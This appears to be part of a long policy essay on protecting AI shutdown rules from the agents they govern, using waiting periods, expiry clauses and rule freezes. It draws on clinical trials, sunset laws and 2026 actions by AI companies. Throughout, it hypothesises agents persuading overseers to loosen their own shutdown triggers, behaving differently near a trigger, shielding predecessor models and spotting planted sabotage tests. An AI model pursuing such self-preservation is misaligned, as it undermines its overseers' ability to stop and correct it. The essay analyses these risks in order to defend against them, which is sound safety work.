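In the political experiments, between 36% and 42% of the AI's effect on opinion remained after a month. Suppose the agent's memo raises each member's support for the exemption by 12 points on a 100-point scale, and members vote for it if their support is above 50. A member who started at 42 would be at 54 on 1 March and vote yes. By 31 March, only 4 or 5 of the 12 points would remain, so that member would be at 46 or 47 and vote no. A member who started at 48 would still vote yes.

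This assumes that the agent sends one memo and then stays silent. If the effect fades at a steady rate and 40% is left after four weeks, about a fifth disappears each week. A weekly message worth 2.5 points, about a fifth as persuasive as the original memo, would replace the loss. The company would therefore have to stop the agent from contacting members about the proposal during the wait. Even routine reports on its repairs could restore some of the effect.

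Good arguments also fade, so if the memo is right, a month's delay makes the panel more likely to reject a change it should make. Waiting for new evidence is more useful, because the evidence can count for or against the proposal. The supplier's logs might take two weeks to arrive and the security team's report three, so a 14-day wait would end too early. The company could make the wait last 30 days or until the report is finished, whichever is later. An agent that helps with the investigation would gain nothing by dragging it out, because that would only postpone the loosening.

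However, a quiet month counts as evidence only if someone uses it to look for problems, and the same is true of a run of harmless exceptions. Anthropic, for example, recently postponed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved staff to security work in the meantime. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that this helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is the company's own count, and many of the issues may have been minor.

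Outside scrutiny can help even if every panel member stays persuaded. Customers, suppliers and evaluators can object to a proposal they have read, but they find out too late if the company only has to publish amendments already in force. The company would need to publish the text, the reasons and the drafter's identity on the first day of the waiting period, and name someone to receive outsiders' objections.

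### Cancelling or confirming

If an approved amendment takes effect automatically after 30 days, a member who has second thoughts must persuade the others to reopen it. Consumer law suggests few people will do this.

Since the 1970s, American buyers have had three days to cancel most purchases from door-to-door sellers. Supporters of the rule expected the effect of a hard sell to wear off once the salesperson left. In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, Sovern (2014) surveyed businesses that have to offer such periods, which reported that few customers cancel. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right to cancel. A spoken reminder seems to help, although sellers who volunteer one may differ in other ways.

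Sovern also discusses a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers, many of whom had recently bought something covered by the rule. None had used it to cancel. The simplest explanation is that most were happy with what they bought. But about 82% had received the goods only after the three days were over, too late to cancel if the product disappointed them. Among the few dissatisfied buyers who did nothing, about a quarter said they hadn't wanted to offend the salesperson. A panel member may be similarly reluctant to offend a colleague by reopening their proposal.

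Cooling-off periods may still work despite the low numbers. Sovern told Marketplace in *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024) that sellers might be offering better deals because they know buyers can back out. A waiting period could similarly discourage people from proposing amendments that wouldn't survive a month of scrutiny. Over four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question on cost said that the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

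Rather than rely on panel members to change their minds unprompted, the company can require a second vote, so that the amendment fails unless the panel confirms it at the end of the wait. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes a study that gives this some support. Customers with a right to cancel didn't change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better, but around 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

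Sweden requires this kind of confirmation for changes to its constitution. Parliament has to pass the same text twice, with a general election in between, and the proposal must normally reach parliament at least nine months before the election. If the second vote never takes place, the constitution stays as it was. The election also lets voters replace the politicians who passed the text the first time. The software company can't safely copy that part, because changing panel members between votes would give whoever appoints them a way to decide the second vote.

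It is hard to know how many bad amendments Sweden's second vote has prevented, because politicians who expect to lose the second vote may never hold the first. The earlier example of correlated persuasion, where a harmful loosening had a 19% chance of getting seven votes, can show how much a second vote might help. Suppose that a month without contact cuts the strong argument's chance of persuading each member from 90% to 60%, and that the delay wins over nobody new. The chance of getting seven votes both times is then about 5%. If the agent stays in contact with members and keeps its argument as persuasive as before, the chance stays near 19%.

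### Anthropic's 14-day wait

AI companies have recently begun to discuss waiting periods, though for a different purpose. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier of capabilities before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

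In his principles for legislation, Amodei also proposed a much longer wait for every frontier developer. For "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", developers could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to enhance the capabilities of future frontier models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). A qualified agency could increase the wait substantially.

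Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day commitment far too short. He reasons that if six more generations of Claude separate today's models from one that Anthropic can no longer stop, the waits add up to only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive. His group's forecasting model suggests that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay these milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the longer-wait estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

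Both waits delay the use of a model rather than a change to Anthropic's rules, so they are not evidence that a waiting period protects a shutdown rule from persuasion. They do show some of the problems a company would have in writing such a waiting period.

The software company would have to define what the wait covers. Anthropic exempts safety and security work from its 14 days, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides what separates this work from capabilities research. A panel could similarly avoid the delay by calling a loosening of the rules a "clarification". The software company would also have to decide what people should check during the wait. Business Standard notes that there is no common method for determining whether a model can safely help to train its successor, so a developer could wait 14 or 90 days and still not know. The software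 company's task is easier because it can list the logs and reports that the panel must see.

The wait also has to apply to proposals to shorten it. Anthropic could shorten its voluntary wait whenever it liked. At the software company, shortening the wait should count as a loosening and go through the full 30 days, for the same reason that lowering the seven-vote requirement has to take seven votes.

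### When the company can't wait

One objection to waiting periods is that a rule may need changing at once. For example, the security team might discover that agents can switch off the software that monitors them, and that the shutdown rule doesn't mention this. A 30-day delay before adding this as a trigger would leave the company exposed.

The company can avoid this by delaying only changes that loosen the rules. Changes that tighten them would take effect as soon as the panel approved them, and so would a vote to undo a recent tightening. If the old rule is about to cause a dangerous shutdown, the company can use its narrow procedure for exceptions, which lets the agent run for some hours more without permanently changing the rule, so such an emergency would never require an immediate amendment.

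Some constitutions have an urgent route. In Finland, a constitutional amendment normally has to wait until after an election, but parliament can skip the wait if five-sixths of those voting declare the matter urgent. For a panel of nine, this would mean eight votes. In the example of correlated persuasion, a harmful loosening has a more than 15% chance of getting eight votes on the first day, compared with about a 5% chance of getting seven votes twice. A persuasive agent would improve its chances by arguing that its amendment was urgent, so the software company should not include an urgent route.

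Delaying a sensible loosening still costs money. If a faulty rule causes two needless shutdowns a month at £20,000 each, waiting a month to loosen it costs £40,000. Suppose also that a harmful loosening would let the agent continue after ten break-ins that should have stopped it. Using the earlier figures, continuing after each break-in would cause an expected £50,000 in damage and save the £20,000 cost of a shutdown, for a total net loss of £300,000. If the wait leads the panel to reject half of all harmful loosenings, it saves an average of £150,000 for each one proposed. The wait then saves more than it costs if more than about one in five proposed loosenings is harmful. A company whose panel rarely considers a harmful change might reasonably choose a shorter wait.

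### What happens if nobody acts

A waiting period does nothing about a mistake that takes longer than a month to discover. The company needs an expiry clause for this, so that whoever wants to keep a rule change has to argue for renewing it, rather than its opponents having to argue for repeal.

Suppose seven of the nine members approve the exemption and, a year later, three of the nine think it was a mistake. If the exemption is permanent, those three have to persuade others to repeal it, because they don't have enough votes even if the company needs only four to tighten its rule. If the exemption expires and renewal needs seven votes, the six remaining supporters can't renew it on their own. The stricter rule also returns if the members are too busy to meet or forget about the exemption. Members who want the agent to keep its exemption therefore have to make their case again.

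Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, makes the same point about laws. Temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but passing anything takes so much effort that this default matters a great deal.

This protection depends on attaching the expiry date to the amendment. **An expiry date on the shutdown rule itself would help the agent.** If the whole rule lapsed every December unless seven members renewed it, the agent would need to win over only three members, or none if a crowded agenda prevented the vote. Similarly, Congress banned certain assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and the ban lapsed despite proposals to make it permanent, without its opponents having to win a repeal vote.

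The company must also be able to tolerate the stricter rule. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models how legislatures decide on renewals, and argues that the decision depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise return, rather than on the temporary policy. If the old shutdown rule stopped the agent every week, the panel would renew almost any exemption to avoid going back to it.

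Someone who wants to keep an exemption could make it harder to return to the old rule. During the year, the software company might promise a hospital uninterrupted service because harmless break-ins no longer lead to shutdowns. By the renewal date, returning to the old rule would mean breaking a contract. The panel could reduce the pressure to renew by forbidding new commitments that rely on the exemption lasting beyond its expiry date.

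### The record of temporary laws

Temporary laws are common and have a long history. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding because it would force legislators to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in public. Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to warn the public. Gersen finds Hamilton's argument plausible but not obviously right, since legislators may pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, or examine it less carefully when they renew it.

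Many temporary laws have lasted a long time. Gersen mentions Japanese laws on restructuring the textile industry that the government extended or re-enacted for twenty years, and a group of American tax provisions that Congress has routinely extended since the late 1970s. Others did end. The law that let the US government appoint independent counsels to investigate senior officials had a five-year limit, and Congress renewed it several times before letting it lapse.

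Surveillance powers are a closer comparison, because they loosen limits on organisations that know more than their overseers about how the powers work. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act with expiry dates on many of its new powers. In March 2006, after intense debate, it made most of the temporary powers permanent. One that stayed temporary allowed the government to obtain business records, and the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress renewed it but ended the bulk collection. The power lapsed in March 2020.

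Congress also renewed Section 702, another surveillance power, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. The 2024 renewal added some restrictions but also widened the range of companies that have to help. These cases suggest that renewals usually pass, but that an expiry date can matter when damaging evidence comes out before it. They also show that supporters can use a renewal to broaden a power or remove its expiry date.

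American states tried expiry dates on a larger scale. The first "sunset" law passed in 1976, and about half the states went on to adopt one. Under these laws, agencies or regulations would end after a review unless the legislature renewed them. The laws soon fell out of favour. Gersen reports that the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to produce few benefits. He quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway.

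Later studies disagree about how well expiry dates work. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that they don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Jones and Quandt, in *The economic effects of sunset laws*, find economic gains in some states, most consistently from laws that apply to whole agencies. They conclude that sunset laws work best when legislators might really let something expire, and when renewal is an active choice rather than a habit. This is only indirect evidence about safety rules, but a panel that renews ten exemptions in a single vote each December would probably also be renewing them out of habit.

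A renewal date also gives power to the people who decide whether to renew. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes sunset reviews as a bargaining tool that legislatures use to limit the executive branch's influence over state boards. The software company's panel could similarly refuse to renew an exemption until managers used the suppliers' logs to produce a full list of the break-ins it had covered.

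### How many amendments survive

Suppose each amendment lasts one year and then needs renewing. If each renewal passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that an amendment survives *n* renewals is *p*ⁿ. The table shows this chance for four renewals, which would keep an amendment in force for five years.

| Chance that each renewal passes | Chance of surviving four renewals | Average time in force over five years |
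|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 4.1 years |
| 70% | 24% | 2.8 years |
| 50% | 6% | 1.9 years |

Expiry clauses are most useful when the people voting on renewal can tell good amendments from bad ones. If sensible amendments pass each renewal 90% of the time and harmful ones 50% of the time, then after four renewals a sensible amendment is about ten times as likely to be in force as a harmful one. If both kinds pass 90% of the time, the company loses about a third of each over four renewals and learns nothing about which are harmful.

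The votes may also not be independent. A panel that has renewed an exemption once may keep renewing it every year. If it always repeats its first decision, an amendment with a 90% chance of passing the first renewal also has a 90% chance of surviving all four. The company could discourage this by asking for new evidence at each renewal and having a member who opposed the exemption open the discussion.

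Once the panel has agreed to loosen a rule, a permanent amendment stays in force without any further persuasion, whereas the agent must persuade the panel again every year to keep an expiring one. Each renewal does give the agent another occasion to persuade the panel, but this is a weaker objection to expiry clauses than it sounds.

The objection is stronger for the first vote, because members who would reject a permanent exemption may agree to try it for a year. Suppose a harmful permanent exemption has a 5% chance of passing and would last for all five years. Its average time in force is then 3 months. Now suppose adding a one-year expiry clause raises the chance of passing to 10%. If each renewal passes half the time, the average falls to about 2.3 months. But if each renewal passes 90% of the time, the average rises to nearly 5 months, and the company would have been better off without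 the clause. To prevent this, the panel should apply the same vote threshold and waiting period to a one-year exemption as to a permanent one.

Renewals could also help the agent if the panel were free to change the text, because the agent could ask each year for a slightly wider exemption, much as Section 702 grew in 2024. The panel should vote only on renewing the same text, and treat any proposal to widen the exemption or remove its expiry date as a new amendment. If a renewal fails, the panel should also bar the proposal for a period such as a year, or the agent's supporters could bring it back the following month.

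The length of the term matters too. Gersen points out that people have little reason to fight to repeal a law that will soon expire, and that they treat a law with ten years to run much like a permanent one. A one-year exemption could therefore stay in force for months after members began to doubt it, because each expected it to lapse. A ten-year term would give the company almost no protection. With a six-month term, an exemption that members doubted would lapse sooner, but the panel would have to examine every exemption twice a year and might stop doing it properly.

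## Freezing the rule while the system is running

During a waiting period, the software agent can keep working while the panel decides how strictly to treat it. A rule freeze prevents this by banning changes to the shutdown rule while the system it applies to is running. A company could write such a freeze in at least three ways.

Under a **launch-text freeze**, the rule in force when an agent launches governs that agent until it stops. The panel can amend the rule at any time, but the new text applies only to agents that launch later.

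Under a **pause-first freeze**, the panel can consider a change only while the agent is switched off.

Under a **no-contact freeze**, the panel can consider changes at any time, but only people who have had no contact with the agent may draft or vote on them.

| Version | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-text | An agent can't get a looser rule for itself | An agent can still argue for looser rules for later agents |
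| Pause-first | The agent can't answer questions, repeat its case or reply to objections | Members remember what they read before the pause |
| No-contact | The agent can't persuade the voters directly, and they have no attachment to it | The agent can choose the evidence, and its users can repeat its arguments |

Under all three, the officer can still reinterpret the rule and the panel can still grant exceptions, unless the company extends the freeze to interpretations and exceptions. The three also do nothing about managers who want a looser rule for commercial reasons.

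### How clinical trials do it

Clinical trials are the closest working model. Suppose researchers compare a new drug with a placebo and check the results four times, planning to stop early if the drug clearly works. If they apply the usual 5% test at every check, a useless drug has a 12.6% chance of passing at least once.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. Their rule uses *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, which is roughly the difference chance alone would produce. With four equally spaced looks, the trial stops at look *k* if *z* is at least 2.024 × √(4/*k*) in either direction.

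| Look | Share of the data | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.05 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.86 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.34 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 100% | 2.02 | 0.043 |

The early looks demand overwhelming evidence, and the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%.

Researchers have to choose this boundary before they see any results. Stuart Pocock had proposed another in 1977, which also keeps the total at 5% but requires a *z* of 2.36 at all four looks. If *z* is 2.5 halfway through, the trial stops under Pocock's boundary and continues under O'Brien and Fleming's. Someone who knows the result and can still choose the boundary can therefore choose whether the trial stops. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, even if they sincerely think their choice is better.

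Many large trials also let an independent monitoring committee see the interim results but keep them from the company and the doctors running the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned in its 2006 guidance on these committees that knowing interim comparisons can bias how people run a trial or plan its analysis. The committee advises on whether to stop the trial, and usually treats the stopping boundary as a guide to its judgment. In 2002, for example, the committee for a large American trial of hormone therapy recommended ending it about three years early because the breast cancer results had crossed a preset boundary and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

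Regulators allow changes to a trial under way. The international guideline on trial statistics, ICH E9 (1998), says researchers may need to change who can join a long trial as medical knowledge grows, but they should do so through a formal amendment and without revealing who got which treatment. The FDA's 2019 guidance on adaptive trials says researchers should plan in advance any changes that respond to the trial's own results, and should keep the comparative results from the people who run the trial. American rules also let a company change a trial at once to remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants, and tell the regulator afterwards.

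The software company could divide the work in the same way. The safety officer would follow every incident but have no say over the rule's wording, while the panel would amend the rule without knowing which agents were close to triggering it.

But trials have these protections because a drug's makers can argue for it. The drug itself can't, and it has the same effect whatever boundary the researchers choose. An AI agent might know its trigger and behave differently near it, and it may have written some of the logs that the officer reads. Blinding is also easier with identical-looking tablets than with an agent that half the company talks to every day. So the trial is a good model for separating the people who see results from the people who set boundaries, but it doesn't show that the separation would survive a persuasive system.

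### OpenAI's rewrite during the Astra review

In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework it was using to assess its Astra model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a Critical level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified those safeguards and said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

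On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Eleven days later, it said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite, already in progress, of a document that mostly dates from 2023.

Nearly all the changes OpenAI made to its practices that month made them stricter. It had been monitoring Astra during training and tests that involved tools, and from 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools. It also put Astra under its strictest security requirements, and a significant number of Astra jobs stayed paused until they met those requirements. OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese told reporters that people could not proceed with their work in the meantime, according to Business Today's *OpenAI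 to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

No new version of the framework seems to have taken effect before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, concludes that Astra had reached the Critical level, and uses the two conditions from the April 2025 version almost word for word. Its link to the framework leads to the announcement of that version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, describes the company as still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. So OpenAI tightened its practices while the framework's text apparently stayed the same.

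However, the old text left much undecided. It required a halt, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would "slow down" development. Some Astra training continued in August under the new controls, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions. This is defensible, because the halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and in early August OpenAI had only failed to rule that out. But OpenAI then announced that Astra had reached the level in the same post in which it judged its safeguards sufficient for release, so outsiders never saw a day when the requirement to halt clearly applied.

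OpenAI had to decide what a Critical standard requires while the model was under review. Freezing the framework's text would not have changed this, because OpenAI could fill a gap in the framework without amending the text. Under a freeze, filling a gap should therefore count as changing the rule. A company could also refuse to start an assessment until it has written down every standard the assessment might need.

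### Whether to freeze tightenings

A freeze that barred stricter rules could have made matters worse in August. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that learns it has underestimated a model should be able to require monitoring without waiting until the model is retired.

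A freeze on only the changes that loosen a rule would be hard to apply, because a single revision can tighten the rule in one place and loosen it in another. For example, OpenAI might replace the requirement to halt with a long list of safeguards, which would add many duties while letting development continue.

The company can avoid sorting such revisions by keeping the old text in force beside the new one and making the agent stop if either text requires it. Suppose that over ten incidents the old text would stop the agent six times and the new text seven times, with five incidents in common. Replacing the old text would look like a tightening, but it would let the agent continue in one case where it previously had to stop. With both texts in force, the agent stops in all eight cases. Keeping the old text can preserve a bad rule for as long as the agent runs. Someone also has to decide what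 happens when the texts require different actions, though choosing the stricter action will usually settle that.

The same method works for measurements. After releasing Astra, OpenAI updated some of its tests of how well the model follows human intentions. According to the change log of the model's safety report (OpenAI, 2026), the company noted the update in the main report and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. If a measurement determines whether a system has to stop, a company could likewise run both the old and new versions and act on the worse result.

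### What counts as running

A freeze that began at public launch would not have covered any of OpenAI's August revision, because Astra was still in training and internal tests. It would also start too late to prevent a change like Anthropic's in May 2025, when it narrowed a standard eight days before activating it. The software company should start the freeze when a model first uses tools or when its assessment begins, whichever comes first.

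The end of the freeze matters more. If the freeze lasts only until the agent stops, the company could switch the agent off as the rule requires, loosen the rule that evening and relaunch the same agent under the new version in the morning. Customers would be complaining and everyone would want the agent back, so a freeze that ends at shutdown would let the panel reopen the rule when it was least able to resist pressure to change it. The freeze should therefore continue through the review that follows a shutdown, and the agent should restart under the old rule.

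Some companies always have a model running. If a pause-first freeze covers all of a company's models at once, the panel can loosen the rule only after switching everything off, which may never happen. A launch-text freeze works better for these companies because each model keeps the text it launched with. Suppose the software company launches an agent every three months and retires each one after a year. It will have up to four texts in force, and a loosened rule will apply to every running agent within a year. The drawback is that an officer who has to make a decision at midnight must first work out which text applies.

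Copies make it harder to say what counts as one system. If each of the 40 copies of the software agent counts separately, the company can stop a copy on Monday, start a new one on Tuesday and claim that the rule's new text applies to it. By the end of the week, the company could have moved all 40 to the new text. The company should count all copies of a model as one system, which started when the first copy did.

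Retraining poses a similar problem. The freeze lasts only a month if every monthly update counts as a new system, but a heavily retrained agent could keep its original rule for years if no update does. OpenAI's framework ordinarily requires no further safety measures for a modified version of a model that was below its High level, one step below Critical, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. Using that test to decide when the freeze ends would be a mistake, because an agent could then get a looser rule by becoming more capable. The company would do better to keep the old rule until it has assessed the updated agent as thoroughly as a new one.

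A successor model can argue for a shutdown rule that favours its predecessor. Suppose the panel pauses the agent and asks the next model, still in training, to review the rule. No copy of the paused agent takes part, but the next model might favour it, as the studies of models protecting other models suggest. The next model would also be helping to write the text that will govern it from its own launch. This is a real weakness of the launch-text freeze. Because the text in force at launch lasts as long as the model does, the final weeks before launch become the most valuable time to influence the rule.

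A ban on contact therefore has to cover other models from the same developer, which will be hard to arrange. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If so, almost any evidence that reaches the panel will have passed through one of these models.

None of the freezes can undo earlier persuasion. If the agent won over the panel during six months of internal tests, switching it off leaves its members just as convinced, at least until the effect fades. Freezing the rule as it stood at launch could even protect a rule that the agent had already helped to loosen. The company could instead freeze the last text it adopted before anyone used the agent.

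Only the no-contact freeze excludes the people the agent persuaded, but a company may not have enough qualified voters left to use it. In a company of 200 people, perhaps ten have never used the agent, and they probably know the least about agents. The company would have to find voters elsewhere and tell them enough to judge the proposal without giving them the agent's account of it.

The hardest case is a rule that turns out to be dangerous. Suppose the rule requires the company to stop the agent by cutting its network connection, and the security team discovers that this would lock a hospital out of its patient records. Under a pause-first freeze, the company would have to cut the connection before it could discuss the problem. A launch-text freeze would keep the flaw in place until the company retires the agent.

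An exception would deal with one incident but leave the flaw in the rule for the next. The company could borrow from the American rule on immediate hazards in trials and allow an urgent correction to *how* the agent stops, but not to *whether* it stops. The agent might get 20 minutes to hand over the records, but would still have to stop. If possible, people without contact with the agent should write the correction, and the panel should review it within days. An agent could still keep asking for more time to stop safely, so the correction needs to limit the total delay.

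### The cost of a pause

Under a pause-first freeze, the company must pause the agent before it can loosen the rule. OpenAI can stop its research jobs within 35 seconds, so pausing is easy, but the agent then does no work until the panel has finished.

Suppose a pause costs the software company £100,000, and needless shutdowns under a faulty rule cost it £40,000 a month, as in the waiting-period example. If the panel is certain to approve the correction, the company recovers the cost of the pause in two and a half months. If the correction has only a 46% chance of passing, as with the seven-vote requirement earlier, the average saving falls to £18,400 a month. Recovering the cost would then take nearly five and a half months, so a company whose agent is due to retire in four months would keep the faulty rule.

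The pause is partly meant to discourage people from loosening the rule. A change that saves only £5,000 a month would take at least 20 months to cover the cost of the pause, so few people would bother to propose it. A company with several agents might be much less reluctant to propose one, because it could give the paused agent's work to another.

But the officer can reinterpret a word in the rule without pausing the system, so requiring a pause before anyone changes the rule is likely to backfire unless the company also makes it hard to interpret the rule leniently.

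The cost also puts pressure on the panel once the pause has begun. Members may approve a change quickly because every day of discussion is expensive. The company can reduce this pressure by fixing the length of the pause in advance. If the panel hasn't decided by the time the pause ends, the agent resumes running under the old rule.

A pause may not deter the agent either. The agent loses a few days of work but may gain months under a looser rule, and an agent as patient as Thornley's would accept that trade.

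### Limits designed to rise

A company can also decide in advance when a rule will loosen. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed something like this for the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, call for "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote more plainly that the limits "can increase over time".

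These are limits on building more capable systems, not triggers for switching one off. But the people who can raise the limits have the same kind of power as the panel, and a system that favours fewer restrictions would have the same reason to influence those people.

OpenAI does not say who could raise the limits. It says that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do, as InfoCom notes. A developer that could raise its own limit would decide whether it may build its next product. If a group of developers decided together, none would have to fear falling behind a rival, but all would benefit from raising the limit. A government agency would have different interests, but it would probably depend on the developers for most of its evidence.

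OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the text has *N* fragments, and the model gave the *i*-th fragment a probability of *p*ᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that gives each 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. A limit on capability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. InfoCom, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without getting closer to the limit. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

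OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Many of those monitors are AI models, so AI systems would supply part of the evidence for allowing more capable ones.

Outside evaluators could check that evidence, and OpenAI signed agreements with four groups in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, whose team of six will spend four months at the company. One claim the team will assess is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to work against its developers, which is close to what the first threshold requires. However, the team can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish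 it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused.

The evaluators also have limited access to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says the evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. For now, the evaluators' evidence would be useful, but on its own it would be a weak basis for raising a limit.

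As in a clinical trial, the rule could specify the required evidence before anyone collects it. For example, an outside group could plant 300 attempts at sabotage, and the limit would rise only if the monitors caught every one. Monitors with a true miss rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of passing. But if the developer could retake the test with newly planted attempts until it passed, the chance of passing within five independent tries would be about 22%. Looking at a trial's results four times creates the same problem, so the rule would have to limit the number of tries or make each one harder to pass.

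Even a well-designed test would mostly use models below the limit, and the monitors might do worse against a model above it. A model might also recognise the planted attempts as a test.

OpenAI's other condition, growth in human capabilities, could be circular. If people who work with AI assistants count as more capable, every better assistant is a reason to raise the limit on the next one. The standard would have to specify whether human capabilities include what people can do with AI help.

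OpenAI's proposal gives reasons for raising the limits but none for lowering them. A standard could provide for both. If monitors missed a serious attempt after a limit was raised, the previous limit would return automatically, and the developer would have to qualify for the higher one again.
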